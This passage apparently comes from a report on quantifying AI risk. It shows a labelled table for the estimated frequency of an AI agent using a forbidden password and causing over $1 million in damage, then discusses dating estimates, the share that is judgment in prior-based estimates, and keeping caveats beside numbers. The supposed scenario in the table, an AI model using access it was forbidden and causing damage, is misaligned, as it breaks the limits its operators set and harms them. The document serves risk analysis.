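| Event definition | What counts as one event | An agent uses a forbidden password and causes damage above $1 million |
| Exposure | The amount of use behind the count | 10 million agent runs |
| Excluded causes | What the number leaves out | Outside attackers; routes that do not need a password |
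| Share that is judgment | Which inputs are judged, and how much they matter | The chance that the company cannot undo the damage in time, set at 50%; values from 10% to 100% would give 0.004 to 0.04 cases a year |

The date of an estimate matters more for AI than for pressure vessels. In SaferAI's models, "state of the art" means the AI systems of October 2025, so a reader in late 2026 who takes the phrase to mean current systems will apply the estimates to the wrong ones.

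When an analyst combines a prior with a record, the share of the estimate that comes from judgment can be calculated exactly. The pessimist, whose prior had the weight of 10 developer-years and who then observed 15, has an estimate that is 40% judgment. For the optimist, whose prior had the weight of 1,000 developer-years, the share after the same 15 developer-years of observation is 98.5%.

Labels help only if they stay with the number. Users of the Purple Book, for example, forgot its warning about excluded causes. The labels should therefore be in the same table row as the frequency, so that anyone who copies the number can only omit them deliberately.
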